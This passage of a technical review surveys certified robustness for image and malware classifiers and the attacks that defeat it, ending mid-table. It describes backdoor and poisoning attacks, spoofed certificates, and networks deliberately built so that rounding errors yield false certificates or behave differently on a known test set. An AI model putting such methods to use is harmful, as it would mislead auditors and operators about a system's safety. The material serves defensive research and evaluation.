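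Almost any classifier would give the slightly brighter picture the same label, even though the certificate doesn't prove it. But an attacker can choose which pixel values to raise and which to lower, and the pattern that made a classifier label the panda a gibbon has about the same ℓ2 length as the uniform brightening.

Changing the type of noise only partly helps. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) explains that Gaussian noise gives nearly the best possible ℓ2 certificates but poor ones for ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Uniform noise does the reverse. Earlier proofs show that smoothing based on vote shares alone can't certify ℓ∞ radii much above the order of 1/√d without losing accuracy. Theorem 2 has the same factor, so designing the noise for ℓ∞ attacks doesn't remove the problem.

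Mohapatra and colleagues get around these proofs by also measuring how the vote share changes as the input moves. This lets them certify larger changes in some directions than in others. Their method substantially raised certified accuracy for ℓ1 changes, and also improved the ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10.

### Brightness, rotations and patches

Brightness is easier to certify on its own. A uniform change in brightness has only one parameter, so the proof has to cover that parameter instead of each of the image's 150,528 values. *General Lipschitz* (2023) certifies 69% of its test images for brightness shifts of up to 0.4 in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across a 224 by 224 image, a shift of 0.4 has an ℓ2 length of about 155, and the certificate can cover a change that large only because it covers nothing except brightness.

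*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) found that random brightness changes of up to 40% cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. It adapted smoothing to changes in brightness, blur and rotation. For brightness and blur, the model votes on copies of the image with random brightness or blur instead of random pixel noise. Rotation is harder because the computer has to estimate new pixel values between the old ones. For rotation, the model votes on copies with pixel noise at a sample of angles, and the proof limits how much the image can differ between those angles.

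Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, certify rotations without a vote. They work at Airbus and ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, and want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their tool divides the range of angles into small steps. Within each step, it bounds every pixel's value between two straight lines and passes these bounds to an ordinary bound-propagation verifier. The tool was up to 526 times as fast as the method it builds on.

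*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) goes a step further and certifies small movements of the camera itself, again with runway images. The results of the three projects vary widely:

| Change | Images | Share certified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 30° either way | ImageNet | 30.4% | Li, Rimanic and colleagues |
| Rotation up to 10° either way | CIFAR-10 | 65% | Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues |
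| Rotation up to 5° either way | TinyImageNet | 18% | Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues |
| Camera shift of 10 cm | Runways | 16% | *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* |
| Camera rotation of 1° | Runways | 1% | *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* |

The verifier proved the runway network robust on 1% of images. It could not prove robustness on the other 99%, but the network may still be robust on some of them. The network's developers had not trained it with robustness in mind.

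A patch attack completely replaces a small area of an image, as a sticker on a road sign does. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels contains 768 colour values, so the change it makes can have an ℓ2 length of almost 28, well beyond the radii that smoothing certifies. A defence called PatchCleanser covers parts of the image with a set of masks, at least one of which completely hides any patch up to a given size. If the model gives the correct label under every pair of masks, the system will still output that label when such a patch is added.

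The share of images a defence can certify depends heavily on how the network was trained. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic-sign images with two normally trained networks, for patches covering 2.4% of the image. Training the same networks on masked images raised these shares to 53.5% and 60.0%.

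These scores assume that the certifier starts from a clean image, which an operator can't guarantee. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that earlier masking methods cannot certify a live image once a patch on it has fooled the underlying model. A mask over the patch restores the original label, so the model labels the masked and unmasked images differently and the check fails. The system may still recover the right label, but without a certificate. MRCert uses up to four masks at once and can certify such images. Its certified accuracy was 35.1% on ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches. The proof assumes that each live image is clean apart from at most one patch, and that the model labels the clean version correctly.

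### Poisoned data, stolen models and compromised systems

The certificates described so far apply to the finished model, however it was trained. In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts the training data. In a backdoor attack, the corrupted data teaches the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small mark, that the attacker later adds to an input. A certificate rules out any trigger that fits within the certified radius, but it doesn't rule out larger triggers, and it can't show whether poisoned data has taught the model a wrong label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, similarly notes that adversarial training can harden a model against small changes without detecting a backdoor.

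Training data has separate certificates, which usually rely on voting. Suppose a developer splits the data into 50 parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote on every input. Each poisoned example can affect only one model. If the vote is 35 to 15, nine poisoned examples can change it to 26 to 24 at worst, so the answer stands, but ten can force a tie.

Describing a poisoning attack fully takes more than one number. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) sets four limits: how many training examples the attacker can alter, how far each one can move, how far its label can change, and how much the attacker can alter the input when the model is in use. Earlier certificates typically gave a radius for only one of these. Rose and Oprea certify combinations, because a model may withstand fewer altered examples when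 each is altered more heavily.

Researchers have done less work on training-time certificates than on certificates for live inputs. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) introduces the first method for training-time attacks that is both sound and complete, but it analyses a training run with fixed starting weights and data order. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the voting approach to language models. It certifies which tools an AI agent calls when an attacker has poisoned 0.5% of the training data. In tests with practical backdoor attacks, the same defence cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%, but it required substantial computation for each answer.

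Cullen and colleagues also name model stealing as an attack that these certificates don't address. An attacker can still learn about the model by collecting its answers, because a robustness certificate only limits how a label can vary around an input.

An attacker who controls the server can bypass the proof by replacing the model or altering its output. The certifier is also software and can have bugs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes bugs in a published certifier that would let someone post a model online that appears far more robust than it is. The paper reports adversarial examples for 8,682 test inputs that the faulty certifier had certified as robust at a radius of 1.58. It also presents a new certifier with a proof that its code is correct. This proof rules out those bugs but doesn't protect the server that runs the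 certifier.

### The case for and against ℓp certificates

Mangal and colleagues know most of these objections. They note that critics call the ℓp threat model too weak, because real attackers don't keep to it, and too strong, because it gives the attacker control over every input value. They acknowledge that few practitioners have adopted certified defences. They still consider ℓp robustness a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses, a basis for broader kinds of robustness, and a way out of the cycle of attacks and patches.

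It makes sense as a minimum requirement, provided that changes within the limit leave the true answer unchanged. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) took a model that classifies handwritten digits, with a certified accuracy of 87% for ℓ∞ changes up to 0.4, and altered digits within that limit so that people would read them as different ones. The certificates held, so the model kept its old answers, many of which were now wrong. It agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those the researchers altered by hand. Mangal and colleagues' bound on accuracy under attack doesn't apply here, because it assumes that no change within the limit alters the true label.

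How serious this is depends on the size of the limit. At 0.4, the hand-made changes altered how people read 88% of the digits, but at 0.3 only 26%. With photographs, current certificates are less likely to cover a change that alters what the picture shows. In one example, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, which took an ℓ2 change of 19, while the ImageNet certificates from smoothing mostly have radii below 3. The more pressing problem for photographs is therefore the harmless-looking changes that certificates leave out. Tramèr and colleagues expect the problem seen with digits to appear in photographs too once researchers can train much more robust models.

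Both sides agree that a perfect measure of similarity is unattainable. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Mangal and colleagues argue that if a second neural network judged similarity, an attacker could fool both networks at once and the certificates would be unsound, so they conclude that simple norms are the practical choice. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) tries to improve on these norms with a measure that depends on the direction of a change and on the input, whereas an ℓp norm treats all inputs alike.

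The claim that ℓp work is a base for wider robustness is well supported for the methods, but less so for the models themselves. The rotation certifier from Airbus and ONERA uses bound propagation, and the brightness certificates and Rose and Oprea's work on poisoning adapt randomized smoothing. For models, Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which ℓp robustness improved robustness to other changes. But Sun and colleagues' models, which had good ℓ2 certificates on ordinary images, lost up to half their average certified radius on images with fog and similar effects. An operator would need a separate test or certificate for each such change.

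The strongest argument for certificates is that they escape the cycle of attacks and fixes, since no later attack within the threat model can overturn a sound certificate. Attackers can still turn to changes outside the threat model, and researchers have responded with new certificates for brightness, rotations, adversarial patches and poisoning. This differs from the old cycle because a successful rotation attack doesn't disprove anything an ℓ2 certificate established. Certified protection can therefore accumulate, though an attacker still needs only one kind of change that no certificate covers. Cullen and colleagues accept that such partial protection improves security, and object mainly to how people may rely on it.

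## How certified models are attacked

An attacker can defeat a certified model without disproving any certificate, by making a change that no certificate covers, using the certificates to guide the attack, or stopping the model from issuing them. Other attacks produce false certificates by exploiting rounding errors, software bugs or a misapplied proof. Developers can fix these errors, but even a correct certifier can issue a true certificate for a wrong answer.

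### Spoofed certificates

A spoofed certificate is a valid certificate for a wrong label that an attacker induced. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, the first attack designed to produce one. The attacker knows the model and its parameters, and tries to make an altered image that looks natural but gets a wrong label with a large certified radius.

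Suppose a clean photograph has a certified radius of 0.4, and the attacker wants an altered version to get a wrong label with a certified radius of 1.2. The model then gives the right label to every image within 0.4 of the original and the wrong label to every image within 1.2 of the altered version. No image can get both labels, so the two regions cannot overlap, and the altered version must be at least 1.6 from the original. A spoofing attack therefore always changes the image by more than the clean image's certified radius, so both certificates are true and the attack contradicts no theorem.

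A change of that size can still be hard to see. If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 change of 4 evenly across a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each pixel's colour values shift by fewer than three brightness levels out of 255.

The Shadow Attack penalises changes to an image that people would notice, but sets no fixed limit on the size of the change. It penalises three things: abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, a large overall shift in any colour, and changes that affect red, green and blue differently. The resulting changes mostly lighten or darken smooth areas of the image. To obtain a certificate from randomized smoothing, the attacker optimises the change over 400 noisy copies of the image at once, so that the model gives a large majority of them the same wrong label.

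The less restricted version of the attack found an adversarial example for every test image on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. The spoofed radii were larger than the natural ones on CIFAR-10, but not generally on ImageNet:

| Images | Noise σ | Average radius, clean images | Average radius, spoofed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
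| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

To save computation, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the possible wrong labels for each ImageNet image, which may have kept the spoofed images' radii down. Given the reported figures, an operator could have caught some of the spoofed ImageNet images by requiring a larger radius, but would also have rejected many clean ones.

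GhostCert, a later attack described by Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025) in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, closes much of that gap. It assumes that the attacker also knows the noise level. A segmentation tool first divides the image along its natural boundaries, and a second tool maps the areas that most influence the model's decision. GhostCert then alters only the five regions that best match this map, within a fixed ℓ2 budget. The Shadow Attack must balance attack strength against its penalties throughout the search, whereas GhostCert searches a smaller space with a single goal.

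Vo and colleagues attacked 100 correctly classified ImageNet images for each combination of model and noise level. They tested three defences based on randomized smoothing: a single ResNet-50, an ensemble of three ResNet-50s, and DensePure, which uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before a transformer classifies the image. The limit on the size of the change ranged from 2 to 10. In one example, the clean photograph had a certified radius of 0.40. A GhostCert change of size 4 gave it a wrong label with a radius of 1.23, the largest that 1,000 noisy copies can certify at σ = 0.5. The Shadow Attack needed a change of size 13.28 on the same photograph and reached a radius of 1.14.

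Against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded on nearly 100% of images when any wrong label counted as success, while the Shadow Attack levelled off at about 40%. These rates may include some abstentions because, under the appendix's definition, an attack succeeds whenever the model no longer certifies the original label. DensePure was the most resistant of the three defences, but GhostCert still succeeded on 30% to 100% of images, depending on the budget, compared with 30% to 65% for the Shadow Attack. GhostCert's spoofed radii were similar to the Shadow Attack's or slightly smaller.

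Forcing a particular wrong label is harder than forcing any wrong label. GhostCert forced the chosen label for over 80% of images against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, but far less often with more noise. In a smaller test on 20 images at σ = 0.5, it succeeded for none of the images with a budget of 2 and 30% with a budget of 10. The rates for any wrong label were 35% and 90%.

Vo and colleagues' user study doesn't quite support their description of the changes as imperceptible. They asked people online to compare pairs of altered images, and between 58% and 74% chose GhostCert's version as more natural than the Shadow Attack's. Nobody compared the altered images with the originals, so the study doesn't show how many people would notice a change.

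Accepting only large radii does little against GhostCert, because its spoofed radii against the single network matched or exceeded those of the clean images. Adding more noise or a denoiser forces the attacker to make bigger changes, but it reduces accuracy or increases computing time. An operator also needs evidence from a source other than the certifier, such as a second sensor or a person who looks at the picture.

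### Certificates as a guide for the attacker

A certificate marks out a region that contains no adversarial example, so an attacker who can see it knows not to search there. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this to build an attack in *Et Tu Certifications*. The attacker needs the model's gradients and certificates and, if the model uses smoothing, at least an estimate of the noise level. The attack looks for the smallest change that makes the model produce a wrong label that is itself certified, since small changes are less likely to be noticed.

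Suppose the clean image has a certified radius of 0.5. The attacker starts with a step slightly longer than 0.5, in the direction that most quickly narrows the gap between the top two labels. If the label doesn't change, the new image's certificate rules out a further region, and the attacker's next step goes beyond that too. Say the label changes at a distance of 1.4, where the wrong answer has a certified radius of 0.3. The attacker can then move back by almost 0.3, to a distance of about 1.1, and be sure that the label is still wrong. Repeating this a few times brings the altered image close to the boundary.

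Cullen and his co-authors compared this with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that follows the gradient in small steps. At σ = 0.5 they found:

| Images | Attack | Images fooled | Median ℓ2 change | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Certificate-guided | 90% | 2.02 | 0.34 |
| MNIST | PGD | 91% | 2.17 | 2.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | Certificate-guided | 91% | 0.83 | 0.53 |
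| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 2.17 |
| ImageNet | Certificate-guided | 63% | 1.14 | 4.49 |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 51.46 |

Using the certificates made the attack faster and its changes smaller, but didn't make it succeed on more images. On ImageNet, PGD succeeded more often than the guided attack, and the gap was even larger at σ = 1.0, where PGD succeeded on 91% of images and the guided attack on 52%. The medians cover only successful attacks, so PGD's larger ImageNet median may partly reflect harder images that the guided attack never solved. At σ = 0.5, the guided attack's advantage is smaller when changes are measured against each image's own certified radius. The typical successful change exceeded that radius by 127% with the guided attack and by 211% with PGD.

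Developers can use the same attack to see how much a certifier underestimates a model's robustness. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the median successful change was 56% larger than the certified radius. The smallest change that alters the label usually lies between the certified radius and the size of the change the attack found.

Cullen and colleagues propose keeping certificates confidential as a defence. They recommend releasing only the predicted label, because anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can recompute the radius. They expect this to make attacks require considerably more effort, but they did not test it, and they acknowledge that a determined attacker could train a substitute model and work on that instead.

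The usual threat model assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the model, and anyone with a copy of it can compute the certificates. Withholding them can therefore help only when the attacker has to query someone else's system. Even then, a visible abstention reveals that the vote was close. Secrecy also removes part of the appeal of certificates, because users and outside auditors can no longer check the radii, although the operator can still use them internally.

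### Forcing the model to abstain

If a system refuses to answer without a certificate, attackers can also try to make it abstain. To do this, they only have to push an input close to the boundary between two labels, whereas getting a certified wrong answer requires pushing it well past the boundary.

GhostCert did this by accident. When Vo and colleagues tried to force a chosen label on the single ResNet-50, many of the failed attempts ended in abstention:

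| ℓ2 budget | Abstentions, σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 84% | 8% |
| 4 | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| 6 | 16% | 52% | 21% |
| 8 | 4% | 38% | 34% |
| 10 | 2% | 45% | 45% |

At σ = 0.5, the smallest budget was too small to produce the chosen label, but it made the model abstain on 84 of 100 images. At σ = 1.0, the abstention rate rose with the budget, probably because small changes leave the image far from any boundary when the noise is strong. An attack designed to cause abstentions might well cause more.

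In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) planted a backdoor that prevents certification instead of changing the label to one the attacker has chosen. The trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the corner of the image. In the version that needs the least access, the attacker adds images to the training data, equal to 1% of the original set, each with the trigger and a random label. The network cannot learn a consistent answer for images with the square, so its scores for the different labels stay close together and the certifier fails to certify them.

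They tested handwritten digits and German traffic signs with certifiers based on bound propagation. The share of images that the certifier could still certify after the attack depended on how the victim had trained the network:

| Training method | Digits, no trigger | Digits, trigger | Signs, no trigger | Signs, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.6% | 15.6% | 38.4% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | 91.5% | 15.7% | 56.4% | 17.5% |
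| Certified | 97.2% | 33.8% | 82.2% | 40.8% |

The digit results are for changes of up to 0.02 to each pixel, and the traffic sign results are for changes of up to 0.005. On images without the trigger, the poisoned networks performed almost as well as clean ones. The largest losses, about eight percentage points, were on traffic signs. A developer who tests only on ordinary images would see little evidence of the backdoor.

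An attacker who trains the model and then supplies it to the victim can do more. In one such experiment, the network still labelled 98.6% of the triggered digits correctly, but the certifier could not certify any of them for changes of up to 0.05, compared with 94.8% without the attack. The paper's abstract attributes this 95-point drop to 1% poisoning, but its tables show that the attack required control over training.

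The damage depends on how the system handles inputs that the model declines to classify. If people reviewed every abstention by a model with certified training, they would check 280 of 10,000 ordinary digits and 6,620 of 10,000 digits with the trigger. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a network to classify an image. They describe an app store that scans new software with a certified malware detector. An attacker who hides the trigger in a widely used code library could fill the manual review queue and delay everyone's updates. A sticker on a road sign could make every passing self-driving car hand control to its driver.

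Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences against backdoors, which did little to stop the attack. Two failed to detect it because they look for a trigger that pushes images towards one particular label. The third removes neurons that are inactive on clean data. Removing three quarters of them in one layer raised the certified share of triggered digits from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% for clean digits. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the system's full load. Operators can also check where their models and training data come from, since the attack enters through them.

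### Rounding errors

Because computers round numbers, a computed radius can be larger than the proof allows. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) exploit this in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*. Their attacker, who knows the model and can query its certifier, moves an input towards the nearest decision boundary by exactly the computed radius, then tries thousands of almost identical changes, looking for one that falls inside the radius and still flips the label.

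The attack often worked, but its measured success rate depends on how the size of the change to the input is calculated, because rounding can make the change look slightly smaller than it is. When ordinary software calculated the size, the attack succeeded on about 50% of random linear classifiers. When Jin and his co-authors used an upper bound on the true size instead, the rate fell to about 5%. For linear models trained on handwritten digits, the highest rates were 23.24% with ordinary software and 0.16% with the upper bound.

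The neural network experiments used only the ordinary measurement. β-CROWN, a predecessor of the verifier that won the 2025 competition, wrongly approved 53 of 2,078 altered digits on a network with a single hidden neuron. An exact solver wrongly approved 1,531 of 9,671 on a more typical network. Against randomized smoothing, the attack succeeded on up to 21.11% of digits, although the permitted failure rate was 0.1%.

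Many of these errors are tiny. One overstated a radius only in the thirteenth decimal place, and an attacker who can make a change that small can usually make one slightly larger, so the operator of an honestly built model loses very little. But subtracting a safety margin from the radius doesn't solve the problem in general, because Jin and colleagues could easily construct linear models whose radius was wrong by more than 0.1. They instead replace each number in the calculation with a small interval guaranteed to contain the exact value, and report the lower end of the resulting range for the radius. This reduced the attack's success on random linear classifiers to zero.

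The risk is greater when the attacker builds the model. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, wrote a classifier that detects traces of rounding. It subtracts 210/255 from a noisy input, adds it back, and outputs 1 if the result is the same number and 0 if it isn't. The number nearly always stays the same if the noise was added to 210/255, but often changes if the noise was added to another value. At the input 210/255, practically all of 100,000 noisy copies gave 1, which certified a radius of 1.26 at σ = 0.5. At the input 0, only 46% did, so the prediction there is 0. The two inputs are 0.82 apart, which is within the certified radius, so the certificate is false.

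The trick also works on images. Voráček and Hein prove that a classifier exists with a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, sorted into two classes, even though each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A company could combine this classifier with an ordinary network to get false certificates on a known test set and normal behaviour on everything else. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected the emissions test and ran cleaner during it. Their corrected version of smoothing takes hardly any extra time on ordinary image files. For the normal classifiers they tested, it gave almost the same radii as the standard method, which suggests that standard certificates for such classifiers have been nearly correct.

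Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found the same contrast in the certifier whose code a 2025 paper had formally proved correct. That proof covers the certifier's own calculations but assumes the network computes with exact numbers. On three normally trained networks, a search found no altered image that broke a test image's certificate at the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3. Counterexamples appeared only at radii of about two millionths or less.

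Murray then let the attacker choose the weights. He added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit network and subtracted its effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two steps nearly cancel. But near 1,000,000, the usual 32-bit format can only store numbers in steps of 0.0625, so rounding removes much of the real signal before the subtraction. The sabotaged network still labelled 98.33% of digits correctly, against 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and the search broke 24 of those certificates. Similar sabotage broke 204 certificates on a set of clothing pictures and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of those issued). These counts of broken certificates are minimums, since the search can miss cases.

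Murray's own certifier calculates how far rounding could move the network's scores and requires that much extra margin. It rejected every certificate that the search had broken, and it takes only milliseconds per image. The extra margin slightly reduced the number of images certified, except on CIFAR-10, where the loss was larger but measurements taken before deployment recovered most of it. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that applies it is unverified.

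The same network can give different results on different machines because computers may add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the order matter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 if the machine adds first and 1 if it cancels the large numbers first. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows how an attacker can use this to build a network that misbehaves only in one deployment environment. It concludes that verification should target the model as deployed, whereas current tools check an idealised version.

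### Faulty verifiers and misapplied proofs

Errors in a verifier are hard to notice. Developers mostly check verifiers against one another, so a false "verified" result is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported that it had verified every problem in a set based on vision transformers, and no competitor could find a counterexample. The result was later found to be unsound because of the way Marabou used an external solver.

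Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount this case in *SoundnessBench* and offer a more direct test. They trained 26 networks to misclassify a total of 206 inputs chosen in advance, while resisting attacks everywhere else. Ordinary searches therefore miss the planted counterexamples, and the verifier has to attempt a real proof. Any verifier that claims to have proved robustness where a counterexample was planted has a bug. The test exposed bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. The 2025 competition included a version of the test, and Kaulen and colleagues note that every problem in that set has a counterexample.

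A test like this helps honest developers, but it also points to an attack. Someone who knows of a bug in a popular verifier could design a network to trigger it. Running two independently written verifiers on the same model makes that harder, provided they don't share a solver or a mistaken assumption.

Sometimes the program works as intended, but the proof doesn't justify what it does. In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (September 2026), Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar audited the image version of the AuditVotes defence. The defence runs a model on noisy copies of an image, as smoothing does, but discards every copy on which the model's confidence is 90% or less. The released code then puts the vote share among the remaining copies into the usual formula for the radius.

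Suppose the filter keeps one in ten noisy copies, and the model gives 90% of those the same label. The code treats the label's share as 90%, although only 9% of all the noisy copies were kept and given that label. The smoothing proof limits how fast the 9% can change when the input changes, but it doesn't limit the 90%, because changing the input also changes how many copies the filter keeps.

Khilji and colleagues give a counterexample in which the input is a single number and σ = 1. The filter discards noisy copies between −1 and 1. Copies below −1 vote for the first label, and copies above 1 vote for the second. At the input −0.1, the first label has 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the label changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. If the discarded copies are included in the total, the two labels have shares of 18.4% and 13.6%, and the two-label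 version of the formula gives a radius of exactly 0.1.

On the full CIFAR-10 test set, the released calculation shows 60.07% of images correctly labelled with a radius above 0.5. A sound calculation for the same filtered classifier gives only 32.02%. Smoothing without a filter gives 39.17%, so the filter lowers provable accuracy at this radius, although the faulty calculation shows a large gain.

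As part of the audit, Khilji and colleagues also searched for actual failures in 128 images, which they chose from a newer set of similar photographs without looking at the model's answers. They looked for changes smaller than the computed radius that alter the label. They confirmed failures in 12 images, with changes between 86% and 99% of a cautious estimate of that radius. The search can miss failures and the sample is small, so the figure doesn't show how common they are. The error is in the image version of AuditVotes, not its separate certificate for graph data. Correcting it requires no extra runs of the model, because the program only has to count the discarded copies.

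### Poisoned training

Certified training makes a model's answers harder to change, so it might look like a defence against poisoned data. In Lorenz and colleagues' experiments, it preserved more certificates than the other training methods.

The results for larger changes are more worrying. For the network trained and certified for changes of up to 0.05, 93.6% of the triggered digits were certified, almost as many as without the attack. But the five networks with certified training, one for each size of change, labelled only 8.8% of triggered digits correctly on average. Even if all the correct labels had come from this one network, more than half of its certificates on triggered digits would have been for wrong labels.

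Lorenz and colleagues suspect that certified training rewards wide margins so strongly that the network, when given random labels, learns to predict an arbitrary label with a wide margin. After ordinary training, the same poison left no triggered digit certified at 0.05, so a system that abstains without a certificate would have rejected them all. After certified training, the system would have accepted most of them, many with wrong labels. The attacker aimed to make the model unavailable but would instead have obtained spoofed certificates, without having to optimise each image.

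Attackers can also poison training data to weaken the certificates of a single class. Lorenz and colleagues cite such an attack on randomized smoothing, by Mehra and colleagues, which shrinks the certified radii of a chosen class. An average over all classes can hide this loss, so developers should report certified accuracy for each class.

Certificates for training data address the cause more directly, but they hold only when little of the data is poisoned. The 50 voting models in the earlier example could withstand nine poisoned images, whereas the attack on the digit set used about 600.

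## Where formal guarantees are used in deployed systems

Formal guarantees appear to be rare in machine learning products. The clearest documented case in production is Microsoft's antivirus software. Unlike the certificates described so far, its guarantee follows from the structure of the model, holds for every input and involves no radius. Aviation companies have run verifiers on neural networks, mostly in trials. Developers of language-model systems use formal methods to check answers against written rules or to control what a model can do.

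### What practitioners report

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), an early survey of machine learning security from Microsoft, reports interviews with a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, so the sample was probably better prepared than most. Even so, only three organisations secured their machine learning systems, while 22 did not and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. (The paper's introduction and Microsoft's October 2020 summary put the number without the right tools at 25 of 28, but the detailed findings give 22 of 25.) Only two organisations chose adversarial examples as the attack that would hurt them most, while ten chose poisoning.

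Many of the security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries already resisted manipulation. Some organisations that rented models from a cloud service expected the provider to make those models robust.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). About 17% had seen someone bypass one of their AI systems, but only five people described an attack on the machine learning itself. Three of the five cases involved altered inputs. Two of those three concerned self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the error on purpose. People who considered such attacks irrelevant to their work most often said that an attacker couldn't reach the data their model receives.

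*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that practitioners worry little about attacks on their models because companies give outsiders little access to them. This lack of concern may be justified, in which case some organisations do without certificates because they face little risk of such attacks, not because they have neglected it.

Other organisations have not considered the question. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through a freelancing site. Nearly half had never heard of attacks on machine learning, 20 had implemented no defence, and none monitored their models for attacks. Their employers and courses rarely required them to learn the subject, it was unclear who was responsible for defending the models, and they lacked production-ready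 tools. But one participant, who worked with military data, said of such attacks, "we see it all the time".

The newer surveys are either small or less specific. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Those with a security background were more concerned about attacks, while a machine learning background made no detectable difference. These results are only suggestive because the sample is so small.

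Two British government surveys cover more organisations but concern AI security in general. The *AI Cyber Security Survey Report* (IFF Research, 2025) covered businesses that used AI or planned to, and found that nearly half had no security practices specific to AI. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026) drew on a broader sample, interviewed between August and December 2025. Among businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had practices to manage its security risks. The two results don't show a decline in such practices, because the surveys selected businesses differently.

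DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) surveyed 50 AI security providers and found that their dominant service was penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. Testing by attack can't give the lower bound on robustness that a proof does.

These surveys don't measure what share of systems use certificates, but people who have no defence at all aren't using them. Computing time and lost accuracy are likely reasons for not using certificates, and Mink and colleagues add that certified defences may require larger models. Hu and colleagues also argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes randomized smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. That objection is less convincing, because operators routinely accept much higher error rates from other protections and Hu and colleagues are promoting a rival method.

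*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies and found limited real-world validation. The review excluded work on cybersecurity and anything published outside academic venues, so companies may use formal methods in ways it missed.

### Monotonic malware classifiers at Microsoft

Antivirus software can judge a file by its features, such as what the program does and who signed it. If some features count as evidence that a file is harmless, an attacker can add them to malware. Some attackers trick the authorities that issue trusted digital signatures into giving them one. Researchers have also hidden known malware from a classifier by appending large amounts of text from a computer game.

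In 2018, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley proposed a classifier that counts only evidence of malice. Microsoft reports, in an undated post apparently from 2019, that it deployed its first models of this kind in late 2018 in the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus software.

These models use logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and scores a file by adding up the weights of its features. In a monotonic model, no weight is negative. Suppose file x′ has all the features of file x and some extra ones. The difference in their scores, s(x′) − s(x), is the sum of the extra features' weights, which can't be negative. So if the model blocks x, it also blocks x′, however many features the attacker has added.

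Take a model with three features that blocks any file scoring 4 or more. Encrypting many files adds 3 points and deleting backups adds 2. In the ordinary version a trusted signature subtracts 4 points, and in the monotonic version it counts for nothing. The attacker has written ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment:

| Version of the ransomware | Encrypts files | Deletes backups | Trusted signature | Ordinary score | Monotonic score |
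|---|---|---|---|---|---|
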